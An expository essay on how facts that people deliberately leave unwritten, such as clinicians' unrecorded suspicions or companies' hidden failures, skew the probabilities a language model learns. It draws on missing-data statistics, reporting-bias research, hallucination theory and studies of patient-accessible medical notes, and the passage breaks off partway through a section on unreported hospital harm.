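# How deliberately unrecorded knowledge affects what language models believe about the world

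## What is left unwritten, and how a model comes to depend on what is written

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of it, called its corpus. Most of what the model can state about medicine, business or history comes from this corpus. But people choose what goes into text. A doctor may keep a suspicion out of the notes, a company may keep an incident confidential, and a laboratory may leave a failure unpublished. These are deliberate omissions, in which someone knew a fact and chose not to write it down, not to release it, or to remove it from a text. Such omissions may distort the probabilities a model gives to events. Researchers have mostly studied what people leave out, what the remaining text looks like, and what a model learns from it as separate questions. They have seldom followed a single withheld fact from the person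 who knew it to a false belief in a model.

For *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten staff members at three German outpatient clinics that had begun to let patients read their notes online. One psychiatrist would not write down a suspicion of "an underlying psychosis" before discussing it with the patient. A psychologist left out worries that a crisis might be coming. But these clinics kept two sets of notes. Staff wrote their usual entry in an internal system and then copied or reworded it for the patients' portal, so the suspicion may well have survived in the internal entry. Some doctors leave things out of the main record itself. In the survey *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, one general practitioner reported writing "only facts and observations" and leaving out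 thoughts that would help the next doctor.

Suppose a hospital later trains a model on notes like these. In one, a psychiatrist describes a twenty-year-old student who sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, and sets the next appointment in one week instead of four. The psychiatrist suspected the start of a psychosis but left the word out. From thousands of such notes, a model can learn that poor sleep and withdrawal go together, and perhaps that a shortened interval often precedes a hospital admission, but not how often psychiatrists suspected psychosis at that stage. The rule of talking first and writing afterwards adds a second distortion. Psychiatrists record a suspicion that hardened in a later note, after the conversation, but never record one they quietly dropped, so the notes make it look as if psychiatrists who suspect psychosis are nearly always right. All of this is reasoning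 about an invented note, and the interviews cover only how what clinicians think becomes what they write.

### Pretraining, belief and calibration

A model's dependence on text begins in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The penalty for each piece is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Over a whole corpus, training lowers the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text and p̂(x) is the model's probability for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the result as an approximation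 of the distribution from which the text came.

That penalty is calculated from the text alone, without reference to the world outside it. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, illustrates the consequence with the word "nurse". Being a health-care worker is part of the word's meaning, while the frequent appearance of "she" near "nurse" reflects how present-day society happens to be. Pretraining captures both as facts about which words appear together and cannot distinguish them. Resnik's concern is social prejudice, but the argument also applies to omissions, because a pattern in text may come from events or from the habits of the people who wrote about them. However, Resnik also expects a model that predicts human text this well to capture much of the human process behind the text. In principle, that process includes people's reasons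 for withholding information.

To measure the effect of omissions, we can define a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a question, without claiming that it has a mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this definition is useful. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. For every case they asked a model sixteen questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability was enough to achieve over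 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted with the wording of the question.

A model's belief in this sense can change. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Pretraining therefore supplies a starting point, which the evidence in a prompt can shift.

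Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it put its chance of settling at 50% or more. Its average stated chance was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Some of that gap may come from letting the model choose the problems, since picking the ones it rates highest tends to select ones it overrates.

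Models are better calibrated straight after pretraining, at least on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) claims more generally that this later training hurts calibration even where accuracy improves. A wrong probability from a finished chatbot therefore has at least two possible sources, a gap in the corpus and damage from later training, and an experiment on omissions has to separate them.

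Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce calibration. They consider all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the share of the corpus that these texts make up with their share of the model's output. If the two shares differ, multiplying those texts' probabilities by a constant and then rescaling all the probabilities would lower the penalty, so training can still improve the model. The comparison is between a model and its corpus, and rain that nobody wrote down appears in neither share. The proof even assumes that the corpus contains no errors, which a selective corpus can satisfy because omitting a fact does not add a false sentence.

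### How a fact stays out of a corpus

Facts go missing from a corpus by several routes, and only some of them involve a choice to withhold.

| What happened | Deliberate? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the fact | No | A patient's blood pressure that no one ever measured |
| It was too obvious to state | No | The man in the waiting room was breathing |
| Someone knew it and did not write it | Usually | The psychiatrist's suspicion of psychosis |
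| Someone wrote it and kept it private | Yes | A doctor's personal file, apart from the official note |
| Someone released the text with passages blacked out | Yes | An accident report with the cause under a black bar |
| The text was public and the model's developer filtered it out | Yes | Web pages on making a pathogen more dangerous, dropped before training |

The third row includes the word "usually" because people also leave things out when they are tired or the matter is trivial. A scratch on a patient's arm may go unrecorded without anyone deciding to omit it. The first row also has a borderline case. A company that declines to run a test chooses not to learn the result, which may do as much damage as hiding it. But nobody knew the result, so this doesn't meet the definition of a deliberate omission.

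The personal file in the fourth row is a documented practice. Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, reviewed 42 studies of what happens when patients can read their records. A few of these described "shadow records", private notes that clinicians keep apart from the shared ones. Hospital archives are mostly private too, so for a general-purpose model that learns from the public web, even facts that clinicians write down usually belong in the fourth row. To reach such a model, the suspicion in the opening case would have had to be written down and then made public.

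The routes also differ in what they leave behind. A black bar shows the reader that something is missing, and roughly how much. A filtered web page still exists, so another developer's model may learn from it, and other pages may repeat its contents. A suspicion that a clinician never writes down exists only in the clinician's memory.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify the reasons data go missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with the three classes now in use. Blood pressure in a doctor's records can illustrate each class.

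If a blood pressure cuff breaks and one morning's patients go without a reading, those readings are missing completely at random. Every patient was equally likely to be missed, so the recorded pressures differ from the missing ones only by chance.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition than "missing completely at random". Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate it with blood pressure. Recorded readings run high because doctors more often measure older people and people with cardiovascular disease, who also tend to have higher blood pressure. Yet among people of the same age and health, those with and without a reading may still have similar blood pressure. In their simulated data, young people without the disease averaged 110 millimetres of mercury and had an 80% chance of a missing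 reading, while elderly people with the disease averaged 135 and had a 10% chance. If the four combinations of age and disease are equally common, the recorded readings average about 126, but the true average is 122.5. An analyst can correct this by averaging within each group and weighting the groups by their true size.

The repair fails when data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself even after allowing for everything observed. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of people whose high blood pressure causes headaches, which make them miss appointments. Even if two patients match in age and every recorded illness, the one without a reading is more likely to have the higher blood pressure. An analyst cannot detect the problem from the records alone because,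 as Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress, a test would need the missing values. The analyst has to argue from background knowledge instead.

The psychiatrist's omission belongs in this last class because the suspicion itself was the reason for leaving it out. Omissions of the obvious belong there too, since writers rarely mention how many legs a man has unless the number is unusual. The statistical class alone does not determine how badly an omission will mislead a reader. Omissions are also harder to notice in prose than in a table of readings. A missing blood pressure reading leaves an empty cell, but a clinical note has no box for suspicions the clinician might have had.

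### The obvious and the sensitive

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unwritten facts before today's language models existed. They had built programs that collected general knowledge from web text, typically assuming that claims which appeared more often were more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned that assumption and gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often people write about things and how often they occur. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed" (2,843,529 times versus 725,034).

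The comparison between murder and breathing is crude because it counts only one form of each verb. The order was also reversed in the output of Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. Knext produced 41,215 claims about breathing and 16,890 about murder, partly because it discarded any mention of murder that didn't specify a victim. Gordon and Van Durme's figures on travel are better evidence because they include actual crash rates. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed once every 122,209 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

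Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave some things unwritten. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so shared knowledge goes unsaid. People also write about what interests them. Either habit can mislead a machine. Gordon and Van Durme recount that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person it contained from that time was. The selective record led to a false general belief, although nobody had withheld anything. This mismatch between what people write and what is true, called reporting bias, also affects newer systems. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds it in models that learn from captioned images.

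Obvious facts do leave traces in text, because writers constantly rely on them. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. A complaint about not having slept in days implies that people normally sleep every day, and a remark that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them. A model that predicts such sentences well could learn the general fact even if no one ever states it. This is presumably why a model trained on a corpus full of murders need not treat murder as more common than breathing.

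A sensitive fact is harder to restore, partly because it tends to concern one person or one event. General knowledge about students does not determine whether this student showed signs of psychosis in March. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with birthdays. No rule predicts a person's birthday, so a model whose corpus lacks the date can only guess. Sometimes a model can apply a general rate to the student, such as how often young people with these complaints go on to develop a psychosis, if population surveys report it. Traces such as the shortened interval between appointments may also help. But a writer who wants to keep a secret has reason to remove those traces too, and if everyone who knows about a kind of event keeps quiet, the rate goes unrecorded along with the individual cases.

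A missing fact also supports different conclusions in the two situations. Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work on how writers leave out what readers would assume anyway. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but would probably mention a birth in Egypt. A reader who assumes the usual case when nothing else is stated will therefore usually be right. The same assumption fails with the psychiatrist's note, because the psychiatrist left out the exception. Without the suspicion of psychosis, the note looks like one about a patient in whom nobody suspected it.

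## What theory predicts for a model that learns a selective record perfectly

A psychiatrist who leaves a suspicion out of a note misleads the readers of that note. If thousands of writers leave out the same kind of thing, they also shift the frequencies in the corpus, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift. The arithmetic assumes an ideal model that reproduces the corpus frequencies exactly, so all of the model's errors come from the record. It shows how people's recording habits would affect what such a model states, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

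A hypothetical large company starts 1,000 projects, of which 300 fail. Managers write up most successes and keep most failures to themselves. The recording probability, which is the chance that a project's outcome reaches text a model can learn from, is 90% for a success and 20% for a failure. The corpus then holds 630 successes and 60 failures, so its failure rate is about 8.7% (60 out of 690), compared with a true rate of 30%.

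The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the share of recorded projects that failed is P(failed) × P(recorded | failed) ÷ P(recorded), where the vertical bar means "given that". The share that succeeded has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes P(recorded) and leaves

recorded odds = true odds × (recording probability of failures ÷ recording probability of successes).

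For the company this comes to (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.095, which is a probability of 8.7%.

*Generalized Linear Models for Longitudinal Data with Biased Sampling Designs* (McDaniel, Schildcrout and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to medical studies that skew their samples on purpose. The BioCycle Study, for example, followed about 250 people through the menstrual cycle and was more likely to take blood on days around ovulation, when hormone levels change quickly. Researchers who set the sampling probabilities can remove the distortion by dividing it out. Someone reading a company's project reports can't do this because they don't know how much more likely some outcomes were to be recorded than others.

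Only the ratio between the recording rates for the two outcomes shifts the odds. If the company wrote up one project in five regardless of outcome, the corpus would shrink to 200 projects but show the correct 30%. Because the rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, the error in percentage points also depends on the true rate. With the company's ratio, a true rate of 5% appears as 1.2%, 50% appears as 18%, and 90% appears as 67%.

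Comparisons between groups can still be right if every group hides failures equally. Suppose software projects fail 30% of the time and building projects 10%, and managers hide failures equally in both. The recorded rates are then 8.7% and 2.4%. Both are far too low, but software still has the higher rate, and the ratio between the two odds of failure is exactly right. Comparisons become unreliable when some groups hide more of their failures than others. A department that fails 40% of the time but records only one failure in twenty will have a recorded failure rate of 3.6%, if it records successes as often as the others do. A department that fails 10% of the time and records failures and successes equally will have a recorded rate of 10%. A model that learned this record perfectly would rate the second department as riskier.

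### More text of the same kind

A statistician who mistook the 690 recorded projects for a random sample would put the failure rate between 6.6% and 10.8%, with 95% confidence. A hundred times as many projects, from companies with the same recording habits, would narrow the range to between 8.5% and 8.9%. Both ranges exclude the true rate of 30%, but the narrower one looks much more trustworthy.

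Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this kind of error. The average among recorded cases differs from the true average by the covariance between being recorded and the outcome, divided by the share of cases recorded. In the example, 6% of all projects both failed and were recorded in the corpus. If recording had been independent of the outcome, that figure would have been 30% of 69%, or 20.7%. The covariance is the difference, −0.147. Dividing it by 0.69 gives −0.213, so the corpus understates the failure rate by about 21 percentage points.

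Meng then splits the error into three factors: the correlation between recording and outcome, a term that depends on the share of cases recorded, and the spread of the outcome itself. None of them includes the number of cases. More text therefore helps if it covers previously missing cases, but not if it adds new cases and leaves out others in the same proportion as before.

Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng used a survey about the 2016 American presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters, about 1% of those eligible, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that more data makes people more confident in such misleading estimates. The correlation in the company example is −0.69, although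 few real records are likely to be that selective.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of vaccination in India with an official count of first doses. Both overstated vaccination. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a more carefully designed survey with 2,700. These errors came from who answered, without anyone needing to hide anything. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), on the limits of passively collected data, likewise concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to correct for poor sampling.

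Training on a selective corpus would also push a model away from the truth if it started there. On recorded projects, a model that assigns failure a probability of 8.7% has an average training penalty of 0.295, while one that assigns the true 30% has a penalty of 0.430, so training favours the first model. Over all 1,000 projects, the second model does better, with an average penalty of 0.611 compared with 0.796 for the first, but no one can calculate those penalties from the corpus.

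Developers often test a model on data they set aside from training, but this check also misses the error. Here, about 8.7% of the recorded projects set aside failed, just as the model predicted. The model is perfectly calibrated to its corpus, but its prediction is 21 percentage points below the actual failure rate.

### What remains knowable without assumptions

Suppose an outsider learns from the company's accounts that it started 1,000 projects. The outsider can then tell that 310 of them, or 31%, left no text. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, works out what such data establish without any assumptions about the missing cases. Recorded failures make up 6% of all projects, so the true failure rate is between 6%, if every unrecorded project succeeded, and 37% (6% plus 31%), if every one failed. The data alone cannot narrow this range.

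Both the true 30% and the misleading 8.7% fall inside the range. Getting 8.7% requires assuming that unrecorded projects fail as often as recorded ones, but 240 of the 310 unrecorded projects (77%) failed. Many researchers make this kind of assumption with little comment. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of top economics papers report missing data and that about 70% of these drop the incomplete observations. A model trained on the company's reports leaves out unrecorded projects by default, because they have no text to train on.

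Weaker assumptions give wider ranges but more credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Someone who knows the company's habits might assume only that unrecorded projects fail at least as often as recorded ones, which leaves a range from 8.7% to 37%.

Even these bounds require knowing the total number of projects. A corpus that records 630 successes and 60 failures is equally compatible with 690 projects and a failure rate of 8.7%, or with 10,000 projects, of which 9,370 failed. Most text doesn't include such a total. A public register of every project the company started would supply one, even if it didn't record how the projects ended.

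A hospital knows how many patients it has seen, but that number is only of limited help in estimating how often its psychiatrists suspect psychosis. If 1% of its notes mention a suspicion of psychosis, the psychiatrists may have suspected it in 1% of patients or in nearly all of them. A missing project leaves a gap in the accounts, but a note that doesn't mention psychosis can look the same whether the psychiatrist didn't suspect it or chose not to record it.

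### What silence should teach

Suppose psychiatrists suspect psychosis in 10% of patients like the student with poor sleep, and never record a suspicion they don't have. Out of 1,000 such patients, they suspect it in 100. If they record 90% of their suspicions, 910 notes mention no suspicion, and the psychiatrist had one in 10 of those cases, or 1.1%. If they record only 10%, 990 notes mention no suspicion, and the psychiatrist had one in 90 of those cases, or 9.1%.

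The same silence should therefore nearly rule out a suspicion in one clinic and hardly change the reader's mind in the other. The rule is again a multiplication of odds:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the event happened ÷ chance of silence if it did not).

When nobody makes false reports, the denominator of that fraction is 1 and silence can only lower the odds. Silence can raise the odds of a bad event where people normally announce good news. For example, a factory might post a notice after 95% of its accident-free months and never after a month with an accident. If accidents happen in 10% of months, a month without a notice has a 69% chance of having had an accident. Statisticians call it informative missingness when the absence of an entry helps predict the outcome.

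To draw the right conclusion, a reader needs to know how often people report the event when it happens. A model cannot learn this by counting silent notes, because nothing in the 910 from one clinic or the 990 from the other shows which ones conceal something. It needs cases in which the truth came out later, such as through a hospital admission, a court case or an opened archive. The corpus must contain both the silent document and the later one, and the model must be able to connect them. When people keep a secret permanently, there is no later document from which to estimate how often they conceal the event.

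### Why secrecy does not fix the direction of the error

Selective text can lead a model to overestimate disasters and underestimate ordinary failures, because recording often depends on how dramatic an event is. In the company example, managers hide failures as such, so the model is simply too optimistic. Suppose instead that 10 of the 300 failures are spectacular collapses, which always reach the corpus, and that the other 290 are quiet failures with a 10% chance of doing so. With successes recorded as before, the corpus contains 10 collapses, 29 quiet failures and 630 successes. A model that learned this record would estimate that 1.5% of projects collapse, against a true 1%, and that 4.3% fail quietly, against a true 29%.

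Repetition can widen the gap, because a single collapse may lead to fifty newspaper articles. The odds formula still gives the mix of texts if the average number of texts per case, which can exceed one, replaces each recording probability. With fifty articles for each collapse and one text for every other recorded project, collapses would account for 43% of the texts. A model that treated the fifty articles as reports of one event could avoid this error. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, though this works better on copies than on differently worded reports. The earlier comparison of plane and motorcycle crashes shows the same pattern without any secrecy.

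A single gap in the record can produce errors in opposite directions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities missed many infections because too few people were tested and the tests were imperfect. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, point out that reported infection rates were therefore too low, while the reported share of infected people who became severely ill was too high. In a hypothetical outbreak where 10,000 people catch a disease and 100 die, the fatality rate is 1%. If doctors record every death but only 2,000 infections, the disease appears one-fifth as common and five times as deadly as it is. For Italy, Manski and Molinari found that the true fatality rate was substantially lower than the reported one.

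People's reasons for staying silent also vary by subject. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people with the lowest and the highest earnings were the least likely to report them in surveys. In online reviews, by contrast, people with extreme opinions are the most likely to write. The surveys would therefore understate inequality and the reviews would overstate disagreement, although the average might be roughly right in both cases. Predicting the direction of an error requires knowing which cases people withhold more often than others.

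### When the corpus describes its own gaps

The argument so far treats the corpus as a collection of individual cases, but the corpus also contains writing about under-reporting. Auditors publish failure rates, journalists investigate cover-ups, and epidemiologists estimate how many infections went uncounted. A model could also learn from Manski and Molinari's paper, which opens by stating that reported infection rates are lower than actual ones. A capable model might therefore give the true rate despite the selective cases. This is a serious objection because the odds formula describes a model that only counts cases.

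Statistics supports the objection up to a point. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) discusses data on wars between countries, with one observation for each pair of countries in each year. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations are of pairs at war. A researcher can collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correct the estimates with one outside number, the true share of pairs at war. An audit could supply that number for the company. If the corpus contains the sentence "30% of all projects failed", a model could work out that the record understates the odds of failure by a factor of 4.5 and correct its estimate for any single project. If similar recorded projects suggest a 20% chance of failure, the corrected estimate would be 53%.

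Even a vague remark would be useful. If a journalist reports only that the company conceals more than half of its failures, and the model knows that successes have a 90% chance of being recorded, the true failure rate must be above 14.6%, compared with 8.7% in the record.

The correction depends on conditions that secrecy tends to violate. King and Zeng require that researchers either include all the wars and all the peaceful pairs of countries or sample randomly from each group. They warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, because the patients also differ in their readiness to see a doctor. A company that hides its most embarrassing failures similarly leaves a non-random sample, so knowing the overall failure rate will not correct the estimate for each kind of project. The correction also requires that someone has counted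 the hidden cases and published the total.

Pretraining also doesn't directly penalize a model for failing to combine the two kinds of text. The model lowers its penalty by predicting 30% after the words "the auditors found that the share of failed projects was", and by giving failure a probability of 8.7% in the middle of an ordinary project report. Both predictions are correct about the text, and a model can learn both.

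A model may therefore quote the audited rate when asked for it and still follow the recorded rate when it judges single cases, a prediction researchers can test. Resnik makes a related point about prejudice, arguing that a model's answer to a direct question need not reflect the associations it has learned. Resnik cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in an African American dialect.

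A fair test would use a kind of event with a published audit that the model can recall. Researchers would ask the model for the overall failure rate, then for the probability of failure in each of several hundred cases drawn from the complete list, including those that nobody wrote up. If the single-case probabilities average about 30%, the objection succeeds. If they average about 8.7%, the model can state the overall rate but does not apply it to single cases. The instructions would have to say that the cases come from the complete list, because a description that reads like a published report suggests that the project was published, and 8.7% is the right answer for published projects.

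The experiments by Smolin and Wilder described earlier give some reason to doubt that the strongest models would show such a split. In those experiments, one stated probability predicted most of a capable model's other answers. But those answers all concerned the same case, whereas the prediction here is about a general rate and the individual cases that fall under it.

### Why the hallucination theorems do not cover omissions

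One body of theory proves that gaps in a corpus lead to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. They imagine ideal training data in which every document is true, contains at most one such fact, and is drawn independently from the same source.

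Their argument starts from facts that appear exactly once. If many facts turned up only once, a slightly different sample would have missed them, so many similar facts probably remain unseen. The share of the training data made up of such single appearances is in fact a good estimate of how often the next document will contain something new. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give new statements about that much probability in total. But it cannot tell which of the unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The result is

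hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

If half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will invent book titles, which usually appear many times, or make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala also construct a well-calibrated model that hallucinates at no more than the estimated rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger in general.

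Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their birthday example, each question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them are birthdays that appear only once, the theorem implies that a perfectly calibrated model will almost certainly give a wrong date at least about 18% of the time.

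The missing mass in these theorems refers to future text from the same source. A fact that everyone keeps out of text will also be absent from the next document, so it adds nothing to the missing mass. In the basic version of the theory, such a fact does not count as true. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that the framework defines facts as the statements that the source can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. If a model correctly inferred a failure that the company had kept out of every document, that would also count as a hallucination.

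Kalai and Vempala note that their results would hold without this definition but would require more notation. A more important obstacle is their assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true or, in a looser version, that none is far more likely than the rest. Selective recording can break that assumption. If a company hides its failures, the unseen statement "this project failed" is more likely to be true than "this project succeeded", also unseen.

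The birthday theorem excludes selective omission in a different way. Kalai and colleagues give every question its own fixed chance of being answered in the training data, so the corpus may mention a celebrity's birthday far more often than a clerk's. But they draw the correct answer at random, independently of that chance, so a birthday in March is no more likely to be left out than one in June. With the company's projects, the chance that the corpus contains the answer depends on what the answer is. The theorem is also no use for a question with only two possible answers, because it subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers from the guaranteed error rate, which falls below zero when there is only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues handle questions with few choices in separate theorems, but they still measure a model against the distribution of its training text.

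Das and Srivastava tie hallucination to a simpler property they call innovation, the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In their framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. They also prove that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination while a model keeps innovating. A model that only repeats its corpus would avoid hallucination and never invent a project, but it would still describe 21 successes for every 2 failures.

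A proposed remedy for hallucination can therefore fail when the record leaves cases out. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses nine. A model that learned the company's record would be 91.3% confident that any given project succeeded, so it would answer. It would gain an average of 0.13 points per question on recorded projects, but lose an average of two points per question across all 1,000 projects.

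## What medical records leave out

The company example used invented recording probabilities. In medicine, researchers have tried to learn about the real ones, mostly by asking clinicians what they leave out and in a few cases by checking one record against another.

Much of this research concerns the online portals where patients can now read their own notes. The broadest account is the review by Meier-Diedrich and colleagues that described clinicians' private "shadow records". They screened 3,143 papers and kept 42, excluding any that covered only people's expectations of a portal. Only eight of the 42 studies analysed notes, while the other 34 relied on what clinicians, patients and others said about the notes.

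### What clinicians say they leave out

Clinicians reported leaving out mainly tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illnesses. Some also withheld concerns and "gut feelings" that could have helped the next clinician. They didn't want to confuse, frighten or offend someone reading the note at home, particularly when the appointment had left no time to discuss an uncertain finding. Many other clinicians therefore leave things out as the psychiatrist in the opening case did, a pattern that ten interviews at three clinics could not have established.

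Domestic violence raises a different worry, because the person reading the portal may be the violent partner. Clinicians said they described the violence in vaguer terms or left it out of the note, and some blocked patients' access. Sweden's portal withholds entries tagged with certain keywords, such as "risk for domestic violence". A model trained on a hospital's internal records could still learn from an entry hidden from the portal, but not from a fact kept in a clinician's private file.

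In the surveys that Meier-Diedrich and colleagues reviewed, between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid in their notes. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* (Blease, Torous and Hägglund, 2020) cites some higher figures. In Sweden, 67% of oncologists (only 43 people) said they wrote less candidly, compared with 22% of mental health clinicians. In one survey in the United States, 69% of mental health clinicians said they recorded fewer details. In another, 26% of primary care physicians had changed how they documented differential diagnoses, the lists of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms.

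Most of those primary care physicians also said they had adjusted their language to avoid seeming critical of patients. About half had dropped terms such as "non-compliant" and "patient denies", or had changed how they recorded sensitive medical, mental or social information. The survey figures don't separate changes that only reword a fact from changes that remove it. A doctor who replaces "non-compliant" with "stopped taking the tablets in May" has kept the fact and added a date, and a model trained on enough text can connect the two phrases. But if the doctor deletes the term without replacing it, the fact is gone from the record.

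The surveys also count clinicians, whereas a model's beliefs depend on how many suspicions go unrecorded. Suppose all clinicians have equally many suspicions, and 40% say in a survey that they leave some out because patients can read the notes. The survey wouldn't show how many. If each of the 40% leaves out one suspicion in twenty, the notes still contain 98% of the suspicions that clinicians would otherwise have recorded, and by the odds formula an ideal model would barely be affected. If each leaves out half, the notes contain 80%, and the model's odds of a suspicion would fall by a fifth.

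Clinicians' self-reports can understate or overstate how much they leave out. They may not like to admit that their notes are incomplete, and many of those studied had volunteered to share their notes, so critics of sharing may be missing from the samples. But in two studies, more clinicians expected to become less honest in their notes than later said they had. A few reported writing in more detail, to avoid complaints about missing information.

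### What the notes show

Rahimian, Warner and colleagues (2021), in *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*, analysed 143,888 notes and letters written by 60 cancer and blood specialists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between January 2012 and September 2016. The hospital opened its notes to patients in November 2013. Afterwards, the average progress note grew from 6,174 to 6,648 characters, and the section with the clinician's assessment and plan grew from 1,435 to 1,597. Progress notes also became very slightly easier to read, dropping from an American school grade level of 11.50 to 11.33. First-visit notes and letters between doctors did not change significantly in length or reading level.

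Notes can get longer even when clinicians hold things back. "I am worried that this is a relapse" is only 35 characters, so a clinician could leave it out of a note that still grew by several hundred. Rahimian and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show whether a clinician meant to withhold information. They also had no comparison hospital that kept its notes closed, so something else that changed between 2012 and 2016 could have made the notes longer.

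Other analyses are inconclusive. One found that notes briefly grew longer, then became shorter over the long term. Two found that notes became harder to read. Mentions of mental health became more common in notes from lung specialists and less common in notes from rheumatologists.

Counts of particular phrases give more direct evidence of whether doctors leave out their concerns. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues report that in an earlier study of oncology notes by Rahimian, "concerning for", which American doctors often use to introduce a suspicion, became less common after patients gained access. "Distress" also became less common, and "improving" became more common. Doctors may have kept their worries to themselves, but they may also have switched to plainer words, or their patients may have been doing better. Blease and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 100,000 oncology notes by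 36 clinicians in which the use of such word clusters did not change on average. They doubt that the programs used in this kind of analysis can reliably detect a change in meaning. A program that counts emotional words, for instance, can't distinguish a word that refers to the patient's history from one that is the doctor's own description.

The surveys suggest that many clinicians withhold something, while comparisons of notes from before and after a portal opened show small, inconsistent changes. These findings are compatible because neither method compares a note with what its author thought at the time. Researchers could make that comparison by questioning clinicians in private straight after an appointment and then reading the note. Before-and-after comparisons also miss older habits of omission. American patients had a legal right to copies of their records for many years before portals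 arrived, so cautious doctors may already have been leaving things out.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Studies of hospital harm do have a second record for comparison. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits the department's programmes, including Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. For its 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, auditors took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients whose hospital stays ended in October 2008. Reviewers screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and physicians then read the 420 flagged cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

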